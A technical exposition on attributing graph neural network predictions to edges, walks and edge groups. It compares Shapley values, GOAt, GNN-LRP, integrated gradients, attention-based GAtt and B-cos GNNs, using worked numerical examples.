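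Layer edges can also be the players. Every walk then has L distinct players, and each receives c(π)/L. Adding up the scores of an edge's layer copies gives the edge's gradient divided by L, which is 8/3, 0, 2/3 and 2/3 in the example. These scores also add up to 4, so more than one way of dividing the walk contributions satisfies completeness.

Integrated gradients, in the form Ancona and colleagues give, produces the same numbers. This method averages the gradient as the input moves in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value. If all the edge weights rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient at weight t is t^(L−1) times the final gradient, so its average is the final gradient divided by L. Shapley values are instead calculated by switching the edges on one at a time and averaging each edge's effect over all possible orders. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong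 and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices like these, including the path from the baseline to the input and what it means for a feature to be absent. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

Edge scores also depend on how the output is defined. According to *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), GNNShap, which scores edges by sampling coalitions, uses the probability of the predicted class as the value of a coalition. Turning class scores into probabilities is a nonlinear step, so equal shares of walks would not match GNNShap's values even on a linear network. On such a network, the two match when the value is the class score before that step.

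For a general network, the exact formula requires the output for every coalition, and 30 edges form more than a billion coalitions. Papillon and Miolane sample random arrival orders when there are too many players. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) describes another approximation. It runs the network on a small selection of coalitions and fits a formula with one number per player to the results. On a linear network, the walks give the exact values directly.

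### Which factors GOAt divides among

Graph Output Attribution, or GOAt (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024), applies equal shares to trained networks. It expands an output into a sum of products and divides each product equally among its variables. In a small example from the paper, the output is the sum of three products worth 10, 8 and 11, each with three entries of the adjacency matrix as its factors. The entry A₁₁ is a factor in the first two products, so it receives 10/3 + 8/3 = 6. As in the previous proof, the equal split is justified by symmetry. A product is zero if any one of its factors is zero, so all of them are equally essential.

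GOAt's general formula counts node features and activation patterns as variables alongside the edges, and treats the learned weights and biases as constants. An activation pattern records the factor by which each activation unit scales its input. In a GCN with three message-passing layers and a two-layer classifier, a typical product has eight variables: three adjacency entries (with degree scaling), one feature and four activation patterns. An adjacency entry therefore gets one eighth of the product each time it appears. GOAt then divides each activation pattern's share equally among the features and edges that can influence the corresponding unit. To explain edges, Lu and colleagues treat the features as constants too, which leaves seven variables in this product.

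Because a linear network has no activation patterns, GOAt's definition gives exactly the Shapley values in the table, 13/6, 1/6, 7/6 and 1/2, when the features are held constant. If the starting feature counts as one more variable in each product, the edges receive 3/2, 1/6, 3/4 and 5/12. Those add up to 17/6, and the rest of the output, 7/6, goes to the features of a and b.

Repeated edges can be counted in two ways. The definition counts distinct variables, so x and y each receive half of x²y. For graphs with many nodes, Lu and colleagues instead count occurrences, so x receives two thirds and y one third. They use this second version in their GCN calculation. On a linear network with constant features, it gives the gradient divided by L, so b → v again scores zero and v → a again ties with v → b.

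The two versions agree when few walks repeat an edge, but a large number of nodes does not ensure this. In a graph without self-connections where every node has k neighbours, k³ three-step walks end at a given node, and k of them cross the same directed edge twice. This fraction is 1/k², regardless of the number of nodes in the graph. For k = 3, a plausible figure for an atom in a molecule, one walk in nine repeats an edge.

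He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that GOAt's scores are built from walk contributions. Before GOAt adjusts for biases and activation patterns, its score for a component is the sum of the neuron-level walk contributions that include the component, each divided by its number of distinct factors. Algorithms for computing walk contributions can therefore also compute GOAt's scores.

### No edge score predicts every joint deletion

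An ideal edge score would let a user add up the scores of any set of edges and obtain the change in the output from deleting that set. Two edges in series are enough to rule this out. Take a two-layer network in which the only walk to the output node is u → j → v, with a contribution of 1. Deleting u → j lowers the output by 1. Deleting j → v also lowers it by 1, and so does deleting both. The scores s₁ and s₂ would have to satisfy

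$$s_1 = 1, \qquad s_2 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 = 1,$$

which is impossible. The argument makes no assumption about how anyone computes the scores, so it applies equally to gradients, learned masks and methods not yet invented.

Different scores put the error on different deletions. Scores of 1 and 1, which both the gradient and occlusion give, correctly predict the effect of deleting either edge alone but overstate the effect of deleting both by 1. Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 correctly predict the effect of deleting both but understate the effect of each single deletion by 1/2. Scores of 2/3 and 2/3 are off by 1/3 for each of the three deletions. The three errors add up to 1 in every case, and no pair of scores gives a smaller total.

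Only occlusion satisfies the Sensitivity-n property from Ancona and colleagues for n = 1, so a score can satisfy that case and also be complete only if the occlusion scores happen to add up to the output. In the three-node example, they add up to 10, but the output is 4. The example's four edges can be deleted in 15 different combinations, and a score has only four numbers to match the effects of all of them.

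Adding the effects of two single deletions can overestimate or underestimate the effect of deleting both edges. Deleting a → v lowers the output by 5 and deleting v → a lowers it by 2, but deleting both lowers it by only 5. Deleting b → v lowers the output by 1 and deleting v → a lowers it by 2, but deleting both lowers it by 4. In the second case, both edges are on the walk b → v → a → v, which contributes −1. Removing this walk raises the output by 1, and the sum counts that increase twice, although it happens only once when both edges are deleted.

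Layerwise scores avoid the problem within one layer because no walk uses two edges of the same layer. An input-level score can avoid it only if the network's output is additive in the edges that remain. A one-layer network meets this condition because every walk has a single edge. In deeper networks, the contributions of all walks that use the same set of two or more distinct edges would have to sum to zero, for every such set.

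*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose predictions are sums of separate parts. It proves more generally that when the target function is a product of features, scores for single features cannot match the effects of all deletions. The smallest possible total error, computed with an optimisation program, grew exponentially with the number of features, partly because each extra feature doubles the number of possible deletions. For a single walk with two, three, four or five distinct edges, the smallest total errors are 1, 2, 5 and 9, spread over 3, 7, 15 and 31 deletions, so the average error per deletion stays near 0.3.

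You et al. also show how to eliminate the error. If the target is a polynomial with several terms, one score per term is enough, provided that each score belongs to the whole group of features in its term. This applies to a linear message-passing network, where each term is a walk and each group is the set of edges that the walk uses. The predicted effect of deleting any set of edges is the sum of the contributions of all walks that contain at least one deleted edge.

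### Walks cannot be read back from edge scores

In the traffic example from Gui and colleagues, suppose that 100 cars use each of the four roads at the junction v₂. All the cars from v₁ may be going to v₃ and all those from v₅ to v₄, or all the cars from v₁ may be going to v₄ and all those from v₅ to v₃, or the traffic may mix in any proportion. The road totals are the same in every case, but an overpass from v₁ to v₃ would relieve the junction in the first case and go unused in the second.

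Changing the division rule doesn't help. Every route uses two different roads once each, so whichever routes the cars take, the gradient and occlusion rules both give every road a score of 100, and equal shares give every road 50.

A linear network that uses the same matrix for every edge in a layer cannot produce either of the two extremes. Node v₂ sends the same vector towards v₃ and v₄, up to a scaling by the edge weights, so messages from v₁ and v₅ split between v₃ and v₄ in the same proportions. To produce an extreme, the network must treat v₃ and v₄ differently. With a separate matrix for each edge, one edge out of v₂ could pass on only the coordinate that v₁ fills and the other only the coordinate that v₅ fills. ReLU units that are on at v₃ and off at v₄ can have the same effect.

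With self-connections added, the three-node example has 17 walks ending at v but only seven edges, so the seven edge scores do not determine the 17 contributions without further knowledge of the network. Some walks also cannot be told apart by which edges they use and how often. In a five-layer network, a → v → a → v → b → v and a → v → b → v → a → v use the same edges the same number of times, but in a different order, so every rule in the table splits their contributions in the same way.

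### Scores for groups of edges

Between one score per edge and one score per walk lies a third option, which is to score sets of edges. The Möbius interaction of a set T is the part of the output that appears only when all of T is present:

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,F(S), \qquad F(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) explains that the m(T) are the only scores from which the value of every coalition can be recovered by addition. The formula for F(S) in a linear network already has this form, so m(T) must be the total contribution of the walks whose distinct edges are exactly T.

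Deletions can therefore isolate a walk after all. Nobody can delete b → v → b → v by itself, but running the network on subgraphs gives

$$m(\{b{\to}v,\, v{\to}b\}) = F(\text{both}) - F(b{\to}v) - F(v{\to}b) + F(\text{neither}) = -1,$$

which is that walk's contribution. Only walks with identical edge sets remain mixed together, like the two five-step walks above. A walk of L steps has at most L distinct edges, so in a linear network every larger set has an interaction of zero. For 30 edges and three layers, 4,526 coalitions are enough, out of more than a billion.

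Shapley interactions are a compromise between the two extremes. They score all sets up to a chosen size and distribute the interactions of larger sets among them. One version, the Shapley interaction index, averages the joint effect of a pair over all coalitions of the other players. It gives 2.5 to the pair a → v and v → a, which together complete a walk worth 3, and zero to the pair v → a and v → b, which never lie on the same walk.

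Muschalik and colleagues compute such interactions exactly for trained, nonlinear graph networks with an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ. The players are nodes, and a node is removed by replacing its features with the average over the graph while keeping its edges. A node's final vector depends only on nodes within L steps, so if the readout is linear, a set of players can interact only if it fits inside one such neighbourhood, and the algorithm evaluates only those sets. For one molecule with 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 runs of the network instead of about a billion. The reduction is smaller for denser graphs and deeper networks. If the readout is nonlinear, the restriction to neighbourhoods no longer holds, because distant nodes can interact.

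Their node scores measure something different from edge scores. A linear network's output is a sum of separate terms for each node's features, so the nodes don't interact under this kind of removal, although the edges do. With a baseline of zero, node a scores 6 and node b scores −2 in the example, and these two scores are enough to predict the effect of any joint removal of features. Muschalik and colleagues mention edge removal as an alternative, and their theorem allows other kinds of masking that preserve the neighbourhood property.

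### Which question each score answers

The gradient shows which edge weights would affect the output most if changed slightly. This is useful when the weights can be tuned, as with the capacities of pipes. The gradient poorly predicts the effect of deleting an edge when the output changes nonlinearly as the weight goes from 1 to 0, as it does for b → v.

Occlusion measures the exact effect of removing one edge while everything else stays fixed. This is useful for studying a single failure or checking whether a prediction depends on a particular citation. However, its scores are not shares of the output, and they do not predict the effect of removing several edges at once.

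Equal shares divide the whole output among the edges and account for how useful an edge is in other subgraphs, but an edge's share may not match the effect of any actual deletion. For example, the 1/6 for b → v is an average of changes that are all whole numbers.

Choosing a small set of edges to keep is a different problem from scoring each edge, though explanation methods often just keep the top-ranked edges. Papillon and Miolane warn that Shapley values are unsound for selecting players when two players can substitute for each other. To extract a compact explanation, they start from the full set and repeatedly remove the player whose loss lowers the output least, measuring again after each removal. This procedure still does not guarantee the best set of a given size.

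A learned mask addresses the selection problem directly, but its scores are not shares either. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that if an edge's gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, the best mask value for that edge is 1, regardless of the gradient's size. In the three-node example, a mask without penalty terms would set all four edges to 1, because no combination of weights between 0 and 1 gives an output above 4. Any ranking among the four edges would have to come from the penalties or stopping the optimisation early.

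An experiment by Ancona and colleagues on images of handwritten digits illustrates how the best ranking depends on the question. They deleted pixels in order of their scores. At first, deleting by occlusion's ranking changed the output more than deleting by the ranking from integrated gradients, but after about 20 pixels the reverse was true. Occlusion had measured each pixel's effect with all the others present, and that condition no longer held once many had been deleted.

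## What activation functions, biases and attention change

Trained networks rarely consist only of fixed weights. Activation functions switch units on and off, biases add numbers that don't come from any node, and attention makes an edge's weight depend on the other neighbours. In each case, the factors along a walk depend on other parts of the graph. The output can usually still be written as an exact sum, but its terms no longer predict how removing an edge changes the output.

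### Freezing the activation pattern

A ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise. These multipliers form the activation pattern, which Lu and colleagues compute by dividing each unit's output by its input. Write P_j^(ℓ) for the diagonal matrix of node j's multipliers in layer ℓ. For a network with no biases and no activation function after the last layer, putting the multipliers in place of the ReLUs gives

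$$z_v = \sum_{(j_0,\dots,j_L),\; j_L = v} \Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} a_{j_\ell j_{\ell-1}}\Big)\, W^{(L)} P_{j_{L-1}}^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots P_{j_1}^{(1)} W^{(1)}\, x_{j_0}.$$

This formula is the linear one with on/off switches between the matrices. Replacing the activation functions with these switches doesn't change the output for the actual input, so the walk contributions still add up exactly to that output. A neuron-level walk contributes zero if any unit on it is off. The contributions of two walks from the same starting node can now differ for reasons other than edge weights, because each node they visit has its own switches.

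Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the corresponding result for ordinary networks, that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals its gradient times its input. The proof uses the fact that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Likewise, doubling the weights of all the edges in a single layer doubles the output, so that layer's edge contributions still add up to the output. He, Rafiey and colleagues write that this sum fails once a network has nonlinearities, which is true in general but not for ReLU networks without biases.

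Deletions are where the frozen pattern fails. Suppose two messages arrive at a single ReLU unit whose output is the network's output.

| Messages | Output | Scores | Output without the first | Output without the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 and −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and −3 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the top row, deleting the message worth 3 lowers the output by only 1, because the unit switches off when its input falls below zero. In the bottom row, the unit is off and both scores are zero, yet deleting the second message raises the output to 2. Within one layer, the scores exactly predict the effect of a deletion if no unit switches, as when the −2 is deleted from the top row.

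Adding ReLUs after the first two layers of the three-node example with a, b and v does not change its output or walk contributions, because every unit that affects the output is active. The output is still 4, and the four walks still contribute 3, 3, −1 and −1. But the ReLUs do change the effect of deleting a → v from layer 1. In the linear version, the deletion lowered the output by 6, to −2. With ReLUs, node v receives only −1 in that layer and passes on zero, so the output falls by 4, to 0.

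Equal shares also stop being Shapley values. For the messages 3 and −2, each walk has one edge, so the equal shares are 3 and −2, but the Shapley values, which average over the two orders of adding the edges, are 2 and −1. GOAt's shares differ from both because it counts the unit's multiplier as a variable. It assigns half of each product of message and multiplier to the edge and half to the multiplier, then splits the multiplier's total of 1/2 equally between the two edges, which gives them 7/4 and −3/4. Lu and colleagues describe this final split as an approximation, since the nonlinearity makes the true shares hard to determine. For the messages 2 and −3, the multiplier is zero, so GOAt gives both edges zero, while the Shapley values are 1 and −1.

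For smooth activation functions, the ratio of output to input differs from the derivative. A tanh unit with input 2 has an output of 0.964. Multiplying the input by the ratio, 0.482, recovers the whole output, but multiplying it by the derivative, 0.071, recovers only 0.141. Srinivas and Fleuret call the missing 0.823 an "implicit bias". A gradient-based walk sum omits these remainders, while a sum built from ratios includes them.

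### Why the Taylor expansion survives ReLU

Schnake and colleagues designed their expansion in the edge weights, Λ, for networks with ReLUs. The expansion requires the functions that update the nodes and read out the prediction to be piecewise linear and positively homogeneous, which means that multiplying their input by a positive number multiplies their output by the same number. ReLU layers without biases meet both conditions, so multiplying every edge weight by a positive number s still multiplies the output of a T-layer network by $s^T$.

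Expanding a ReLU network around a reference point can go wrong if a unit switches on or off between that point and the actual input. Schnake and colleagues avoid this by using sΛ as the reference point, which shrinks every edge weight by the same factor s. This never changes the sign of a unit's input, so the same units stay on as the weights shrink. Between Λ and sΛ, the output is therefore a single polynomial whose terms all have degree T.

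In the three-node example, p, q, r and s are the weights of a → v, b → v, v → a and v → b. With ReLUs and non-negative weights, the output is (3p − q)(pr + qs) when q is less than 3p, and zero otherwise. Shrinking all four weights by the same factor keeps q below 3p. Deleting a → v sets p to zero, so q is no longer below 3p and the output is zero. The expansion guarantees that the scores add up to the output, but this guarantee concerns shrinking all the edges together. It doesn't ensure that the scores predict the effect of deleting one edge.

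As in the linear case, each of these terms belongs to a bag of T edges. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$ are the weights of the edges in a bag, with a repeated edge listed every time it occurs, the bag's score is

$$R_{\text{bag}} = \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_T}{N}\; \frac{\partial^T f}{\partial \lambda_1\, \partial \lambda_2 \cdots \partial \lambda_T},$$

where N is the product of the factorials of the number of times each edge occurs. For the bag with two copies of a → v and one of v → a, the third derivative is 6 and N is 2, so the score is 3.

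If each layer again has its own copy of the weights, the bag's contribution can be split into walks. The third derivative in this example becomes a sum of 27 terms, and the 21 that use a layer more than once are zero. The remaining six include two terms for each of the three possible orders of the edges. Only the order a → v, v → a, a → v forms a walk, and its two terms each equal 3. Dividing their sum by N corrects for the double counting and gives 3, the contribution of a → v → a → v.

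The same scores come from a chain of first derivatives, which is far easier to compute. For a walk whose last three nodes are K, L and M, the procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

$$R_{LM} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda^\star_{LM}}\, \lambda^\star_{LM}, \qquad R_{KLM} = \frac{\partial R_{LM}}{\partial \lambda^\star_{KL}}\, \lambda^\star_{KL},$$

and so on down to the first layer. The star marks a weight that belongs to one layer. Schnake and colleagues call this GNN-GI, for "gradient times input", and its scores are the walk contributions under the frozen activation pattern.

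### Relevance propagation and its parameter

Schnake and colleagues use GNN-GI mainly as a baseline because its scores do not add up to the output if the network has biases, and because gradients in deep networks are noisy. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions with different gradients, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a tiny change in the input can produce a very different gradient.

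Their main method, GNN-LRP, replaces each gradient step with a step of layer-wise relevance propagation. Let j be a unit at node J, and let k be a unit at node K in the next layer. For a GCN layer, the LRP-γ rule first gives the message from j to k an adjusted size,

$$g_{jk} = \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \big(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})\big),$$

where h_j is the activation of j and w_jk is the weight from j to k. Unit k then divides its score among all the messages that reached it, in proportion to these sizes:

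$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{g_{jk}}{\sum_{i} g_{ik}}\; R_{kL\dots}.$$

Here i runs over the units of every node that sends messages to K. The parameter γ enlarges the positive weights before the division, which reduces the cancellation between positive and negative messages. The rule follows one walk by summing over only the units of node K, whereas ordinary LRP sums over every unit in the layer.

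With γ = 0, the rule gives the same scores as GNN-GI. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already shown that basic LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear. A unit that receives the messages 3 and −2 and has a score of 1 to divide between them illustrates the effect of larger values of γ. The message of −2 comes from an activation of 2 and a weight of −1.

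| γ | Score of the message 3 | Score of the message −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1/3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1 for every γ. A large γ matches the effect of deleting the first message, which lowers the output by 1, and γ = 0 matches the effect of deleting the second, which raises it by 2, but no value matches both. Setting γ = 1/3 gives the Shapley values for this pair. For messages m and −n, with m larger than n, the required value is 1 − n/m, so it changes from unit to unit. If the unit is off, it has no score to divide, so γ makes no difference.

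The user therefore has to choose γ, and the walk scores depend on that choice. For a GIN trained to distinguish two kinds of random graph, Schnake and colleagues used γ = 2 in the first layer and γ = 1 in the second. For SchNet, the network for molecules, they had to use γ = 0 because of its architecture, so GNN-LRP and GNN-GI gave identical results.

They justify the rule by Deep Taylor Decomposition, which treats LRP as a separate first-order Taylor expansion at every unit. They assume that a unit's score equals its activation times a factor that is approximately constant nearby, then check that the rule gives scores of the same form in the next layer down. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show that this theory constrains the scores very little. Each expansion needs a reference point, called a root point. If the root points stay constant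 when the layer's input changes slightly, the result takes a form similar to gradient times input. If they depend on the input, a suitable choice can produce any explanation. In a small trained network, Sixt and Landgraf also found many root points outside the input's linear region, where the expansion is not valid.

They connect this to an earlier finding that some LRP rules give nearly the same picture after the last layer is randomised. Those rules multiply matrices with only positive entries, and such products quickly approach a rank-one matrix, which retains almost nothing about the later layers. LRP-γ moves towards a rule of this kind as γ grows, because negative weights have relatively less influence. A moderate γ may well reduce noise, but the support for using one comes from node-removal tests, in which GNN-LRP generally beat GNN-GI, and not from the Taylor theorem.

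### Biases are walks that start in the middle

A bias enters at a node in some layer and then travels along the remaining edges. For a GCN with three message-passing layers and a two-layer classifier, Lu and colleagues' expansion has six groups of terms, one from the node features and five from the biases. The node-feature terms cross three edges, the first layer's bias terms cross two, and the second layer's cross one. The bias terms from the third layer and the classifier cross none.

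Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the full sum is exact for a ReLU network with biases b:

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f(x; b)^{\top} x + \nabla_b f(x; b)^{\top} b.$$

Completeness is therefore restored if the biases also receive scores. For edges, the shortfall depends on the layer. The edges of layer ℓ carry the contributions of the input and of all biases in earlier layers, so their scores sum to the output minus the contributions of biases from layer ℓ onwards. The biases can be large. Batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using averages from training, acts partly as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

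Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still be misleading near a threshold. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a ReLU unit with input x and a bias of −10. If x is just below 10, the output is zero, and so are the contributions of x and the bias. If x is just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but the split assigns about 10 to x and about −10 to the bias. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. With a reference of zero, it assigns x only the small output that x produced.

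A network can also produce an output when the graph is empty. With all edges, self-connections and features set to zero, Lu and colleagues' GCN still outputs whatever its last three sets of biases produce. Some units are on even without input, so GOAt subtracts the shares that inputs would otherwise receive for switching them on. In their synthetic experiments, Schnake and colleagues avoided this problem by training the networks with biases constrained to be zero or negative, so that a ReLU unit stays off when it receives no messages.

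Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with one score per input cannot, in general, both account for the full output and depend only on the linear formula that applies around the input. With D inputs, that formula has D weights and a bias, but the map has only D scores. Their example applies integrated gradients to a function that equals 3x₁ + x₂ when both inputs exceed 1, and x₁ + 3x₂ when neither does. At (4, 4), x₁ scores 10 and x₂ scores 6. At (1.5, 1.5), x₁ scores 2.5 and x₂ scores 3.5, so the ranking reverses although the same formula applies at both points.

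### Two edges that can replace each other

Consider a network that detects whether a node has at least one infected neighbour. Each infected neighbour sends a message of 1, and the output should be 1 however many there are. For two neighbours with messages a and b, one way to compute this is

$$\min(1,\, a + b) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

When a = b = 1, the ReLU's input is −1, so the unit is off and both edges have a gradient of zero. Deleting either edge raises the input to 0, where the unit still outputs zero, so both occlusion scores are also zero. The frozen formula assigns the network's whole output to the final bias of 1, even though deleting both edges lowers that output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network like this to show that gradients and single removals both fail when an output has saturated.

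This is the reverse of two edges in series, where deleting either edge removes everything and the occlusion scores sum to twice the joint effect. Here the scores sum to zero. This could not happen with two edges in the same layer of a linear network, because their deletion effects always add. Interactions also no longer correspond to walks. The Möbius interaction of the two edges is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, although no walk uses both.

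Methods that compare the actual graph with other inputs do assign credit. Shapley values give each edge 1/2, because whichever edge is added first raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients also give each edge 1/2, since the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from zero and 0 along the second. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same result if both reference messages are zero. LRP, however, gives the edges no credit, because the hidden unit is off and passes no score back.

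Removing the biases would rule out this function, but edges could still be redundant. A ReLU network without biases can compute the larger of two non-negative messages as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). For a = 3 and b = 2, the output is 3, and the frozen formula assigns 3 to the first edge and 0 to the second. Deleting the first edge lowers the output by only 1, because the output is then b = 2. Deleting only the second changes nothing, and deleting both lowers the output by 3. The scores add up to the output and correctly predict the effect of deleting both edges, but they don't show that the second edge can partly replace the first.

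### Linear behaviour on average

He, Rafiey and colleagues offer a justification for applying linear results to ReLU networks. Following the earlier work on training by Choromanska, Kawaguchi and others, they assume that each ReLU unit is on independently of the others, with the same probability ρ. Every neuron-level walk in an L-layer network passes through L − 1 hidden units, one per layer, so all of them are on with probability ρ^(L−1). The average output is then

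$$\mathbb{E}[z_v] = \rho^{L-1} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,E^{(\ell)}} \widetilde{C}^{(\ell)}(i,j),$$

where C̃ is the layerwise contribution in the linear network with the same matrices and no ReLUs. Their version has ρ^L, although their last layer has no activation function. The difference doesn't affect the ranking of edges, because all the contributions shrink by the same factor.

If the assumption holds, the linear network gives the right proportions on average over random activation patterns. But the input to a prediction determines a single pattern. With three layers and ρ = 1/2, a neuron-level walk that contributes 4 in the linear network contributes 4 in a quarter of the patterns and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1. Averaging over many walks could reduce this variation if they switched on and off independently, but walks that share a unit all switch off when that unit is inactive.

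The assumption also ignores that a ReLU's input determines whether it is on. Suppose a unit's input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average output is 1/2, because it is on only when the input is positive. If it were on half the time independently of the input, its average output would be zero. For the messages 2 and −3, the assumption with ρ = 1/2 gives an average of −1/2, which is impossible because a ReLU's output is never negative. Independence between nodes is also implausible, because all nodes share the same matrices, so two nodes with identical surroundings have identical activation patterns.

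Most importantly for edge scores, the assumption keeps the pattern's probabilities the same when an edge is deleted. In the one-unit example, the predictions fail because deleting the edge causes switching, so an argument that excludes such switching cannot show that the predictions are reliable.

In experiments by He, Rafiey and colleagues, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion had very high cosine similarity in every layer of a trained four-layer ReLU network that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infection. This suggests that deleting an edge from one layer seldom turned enough units on or off to change the overall pattern of scores. But cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest scores, so it could be high even if units switching on or off hid the effects of a few edges. The result also does not test the independence assumption, because the gradients came from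 the trained network with its actual activation pattern.

The same paper tests whole input edges on real datasets by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps and checking whether its gradient changes sign. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. This can happen without a ReLU switching, since the gradient of b → v changes sign in a linear network as soon as the edge's weight passes 1. Either way, a sign change means that the gradient at the actual graph is a poor guide to the edge's effect at lower weights.

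### When an edge's weight depends on its neighbours

Attention weights can be frozen as well. If every a_vu keeps its actual value, the walk sum for a GAT is as exact as for a GCN with the same activation function. A deletion, however, changes the weights of the edges that remain. In one attention layer, node v receives the weighted average z = Σ α_u m_u of its neighbours' messages, where the weights α_u add up to one. Without the edge from u, the softmax divides the other weights by 1 − α_u, and the output falls by

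$$\frac{\alpha_u\,(m_u - z)}{1 - \alpha_u}.$$

When an edge is deleted and the remaining attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the change in output depends on how far the deleted message was from the average. The edge's contribution, computed with attention weights held fixed, is instead α_u m_u, the weight on neighbour u times its message. If two neighbours have equal weights and messages 3 and 1, the output is 2 and the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5. Deleting the first edge lowers the output by 1, while deleting the second raises it by 1 even though its contribution is positive. A GCN that recomputes its degree scaling after a deletion has a milder version of the same problem.

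GAtt, the method of Shin and colleagues, turns the attention weights of a trained network into edge scores. For the edge from i to j and target node v, the score is

$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L) \cdots A(m+1)\big]_{v,j}\, \big[A(m)\big]_{j,i},$$

where A(m) is the matrix of attention weights in layer m. Each layer's attention weight is multiplied by the total attention along all routes from j to the target, and the results are added. For the edge from node 40 to node 27 in their infection example, the strengths of 0.25 and 0.225 that reach the target add up to a score of 0.475. The usual alternative takes the plain average of the two attention weights, 0.575.

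The attention weights arriving at a node add up to one, so the steps before the edge contribute a factor of one. An edge's GAtt score is therefore its gradient in a network with frozen attention in which every feature and matrix equals 1. Equivalently, the score is the expected number of times a random walker crosses the edge if it starts at the target and follows the attention weights backwards for L steps. With self-connections included, the scores add up to L. Scores are never negative, and an edge from a neighbour whose features are all zero can still score highly, because GAtt ignores what the messages contain.

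Shin and colleagues tested the scores on seven real networks of papers and web pages. For 100 random target nodes in each, they set one edge's attention score to zero before the softmax, recorded the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the edge scores. The ranges below cover all seven networks and models with two and three layers. GATv2 is the version of GAT by Brody, Alon and Yahav.

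| Network | GAtt | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.37 |
| GATv2 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

For the original GAT, following attention along walks makes a large difference. Removing the adjustment for later steps reduced the correlation for a three-layer GAT on the Pubmed citation graph from 0.85 to 0.42. For GATv2, the scores were a poor guide to the size of the drop, and random scores did slightly better for the three-layer version on one dataset. GAtt was better at identifying which edges would change the predicted class. On Cora with two layers, the probability that such an edge outranked one that made no difference was 0.98 for GAT and 0.96 for GATv2.

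The test sets an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which does not remove the edge. The zero becomes e⁰ = 1 before normalisation, so the edge keeps some weight, and an edge whose original score was negative gains weight. Shin and colleagues chose this to avoid giving the network a kind of graph it had not seen in training. The correlations therefore concern changes in attention and may not hold when edges are deleted.

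They also trained three-layer networks on synthetic tasks with known answers. In the infection task, the correct edges form the path from an infected node to the target. GAtt ranked a correct edge above an incorrect one with probability 0.998 for GAT and 0.86 for GATv2. Plain averaging reached 0.88 for GAT and 0.47 for GATv2, where chance is 0.5. These results support GAtt as a way to interpret attention, but the GATv2 correlations are too weak to support their general conclusion that attention-based networks are "highly explainable".

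### Networks built to decompose exactly

Another approach is to change the network instead of the explanation. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the matrices, biases and activation functions of a GIN with B-cos transforms. For an input vector x and a weight vector ŵ of length 1, a B-cos unit outputs

$$|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^{\top} x.$$

With B = 1, a B-cos unit is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, it responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. If the cosine factor is held fixed at its value for a given input, the unit is linear and has no bias. Stacking such units and summing over neighbours preserves this property, so the whole prediction is a single input-dependent matrix applied to the node features, and the features' contributions add up to it exactly.

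A ReLU network without biases has the same kind of exactness, as Groß and colleagues acknowledge. In their view, B-cos training makes the contributions more meaningful because it pushes the weights to line up with the inputs that matter. But an exact contribution still doesn't predict how the output changes when a message is deleted. Suppose messages (3, 0) and (0, 4) arrive at a unit with B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0). Their sum has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with ŵ, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The first message contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing, yet deleting the second raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

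Groß and colleagues compared B-cos networks (with B = 2) with ordinary GINs, averaging over five training runs. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, has a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Ordinary GIN | B-cos GIN |
|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (activity against lung cancer) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| MolHIV (inhibition of HIV) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| PATTERN (node classification in random graphs) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
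| MNIST-75sp (digits as graphs of image patches) | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The losses on the two molecular datasets are substantial for anyone who needs the best predictions. A fully linear update would increase these losses. In a separate comparison on validation data, the F1 score on NCI1 was 0.58 with B = 1 and 0.70 with B = 2.

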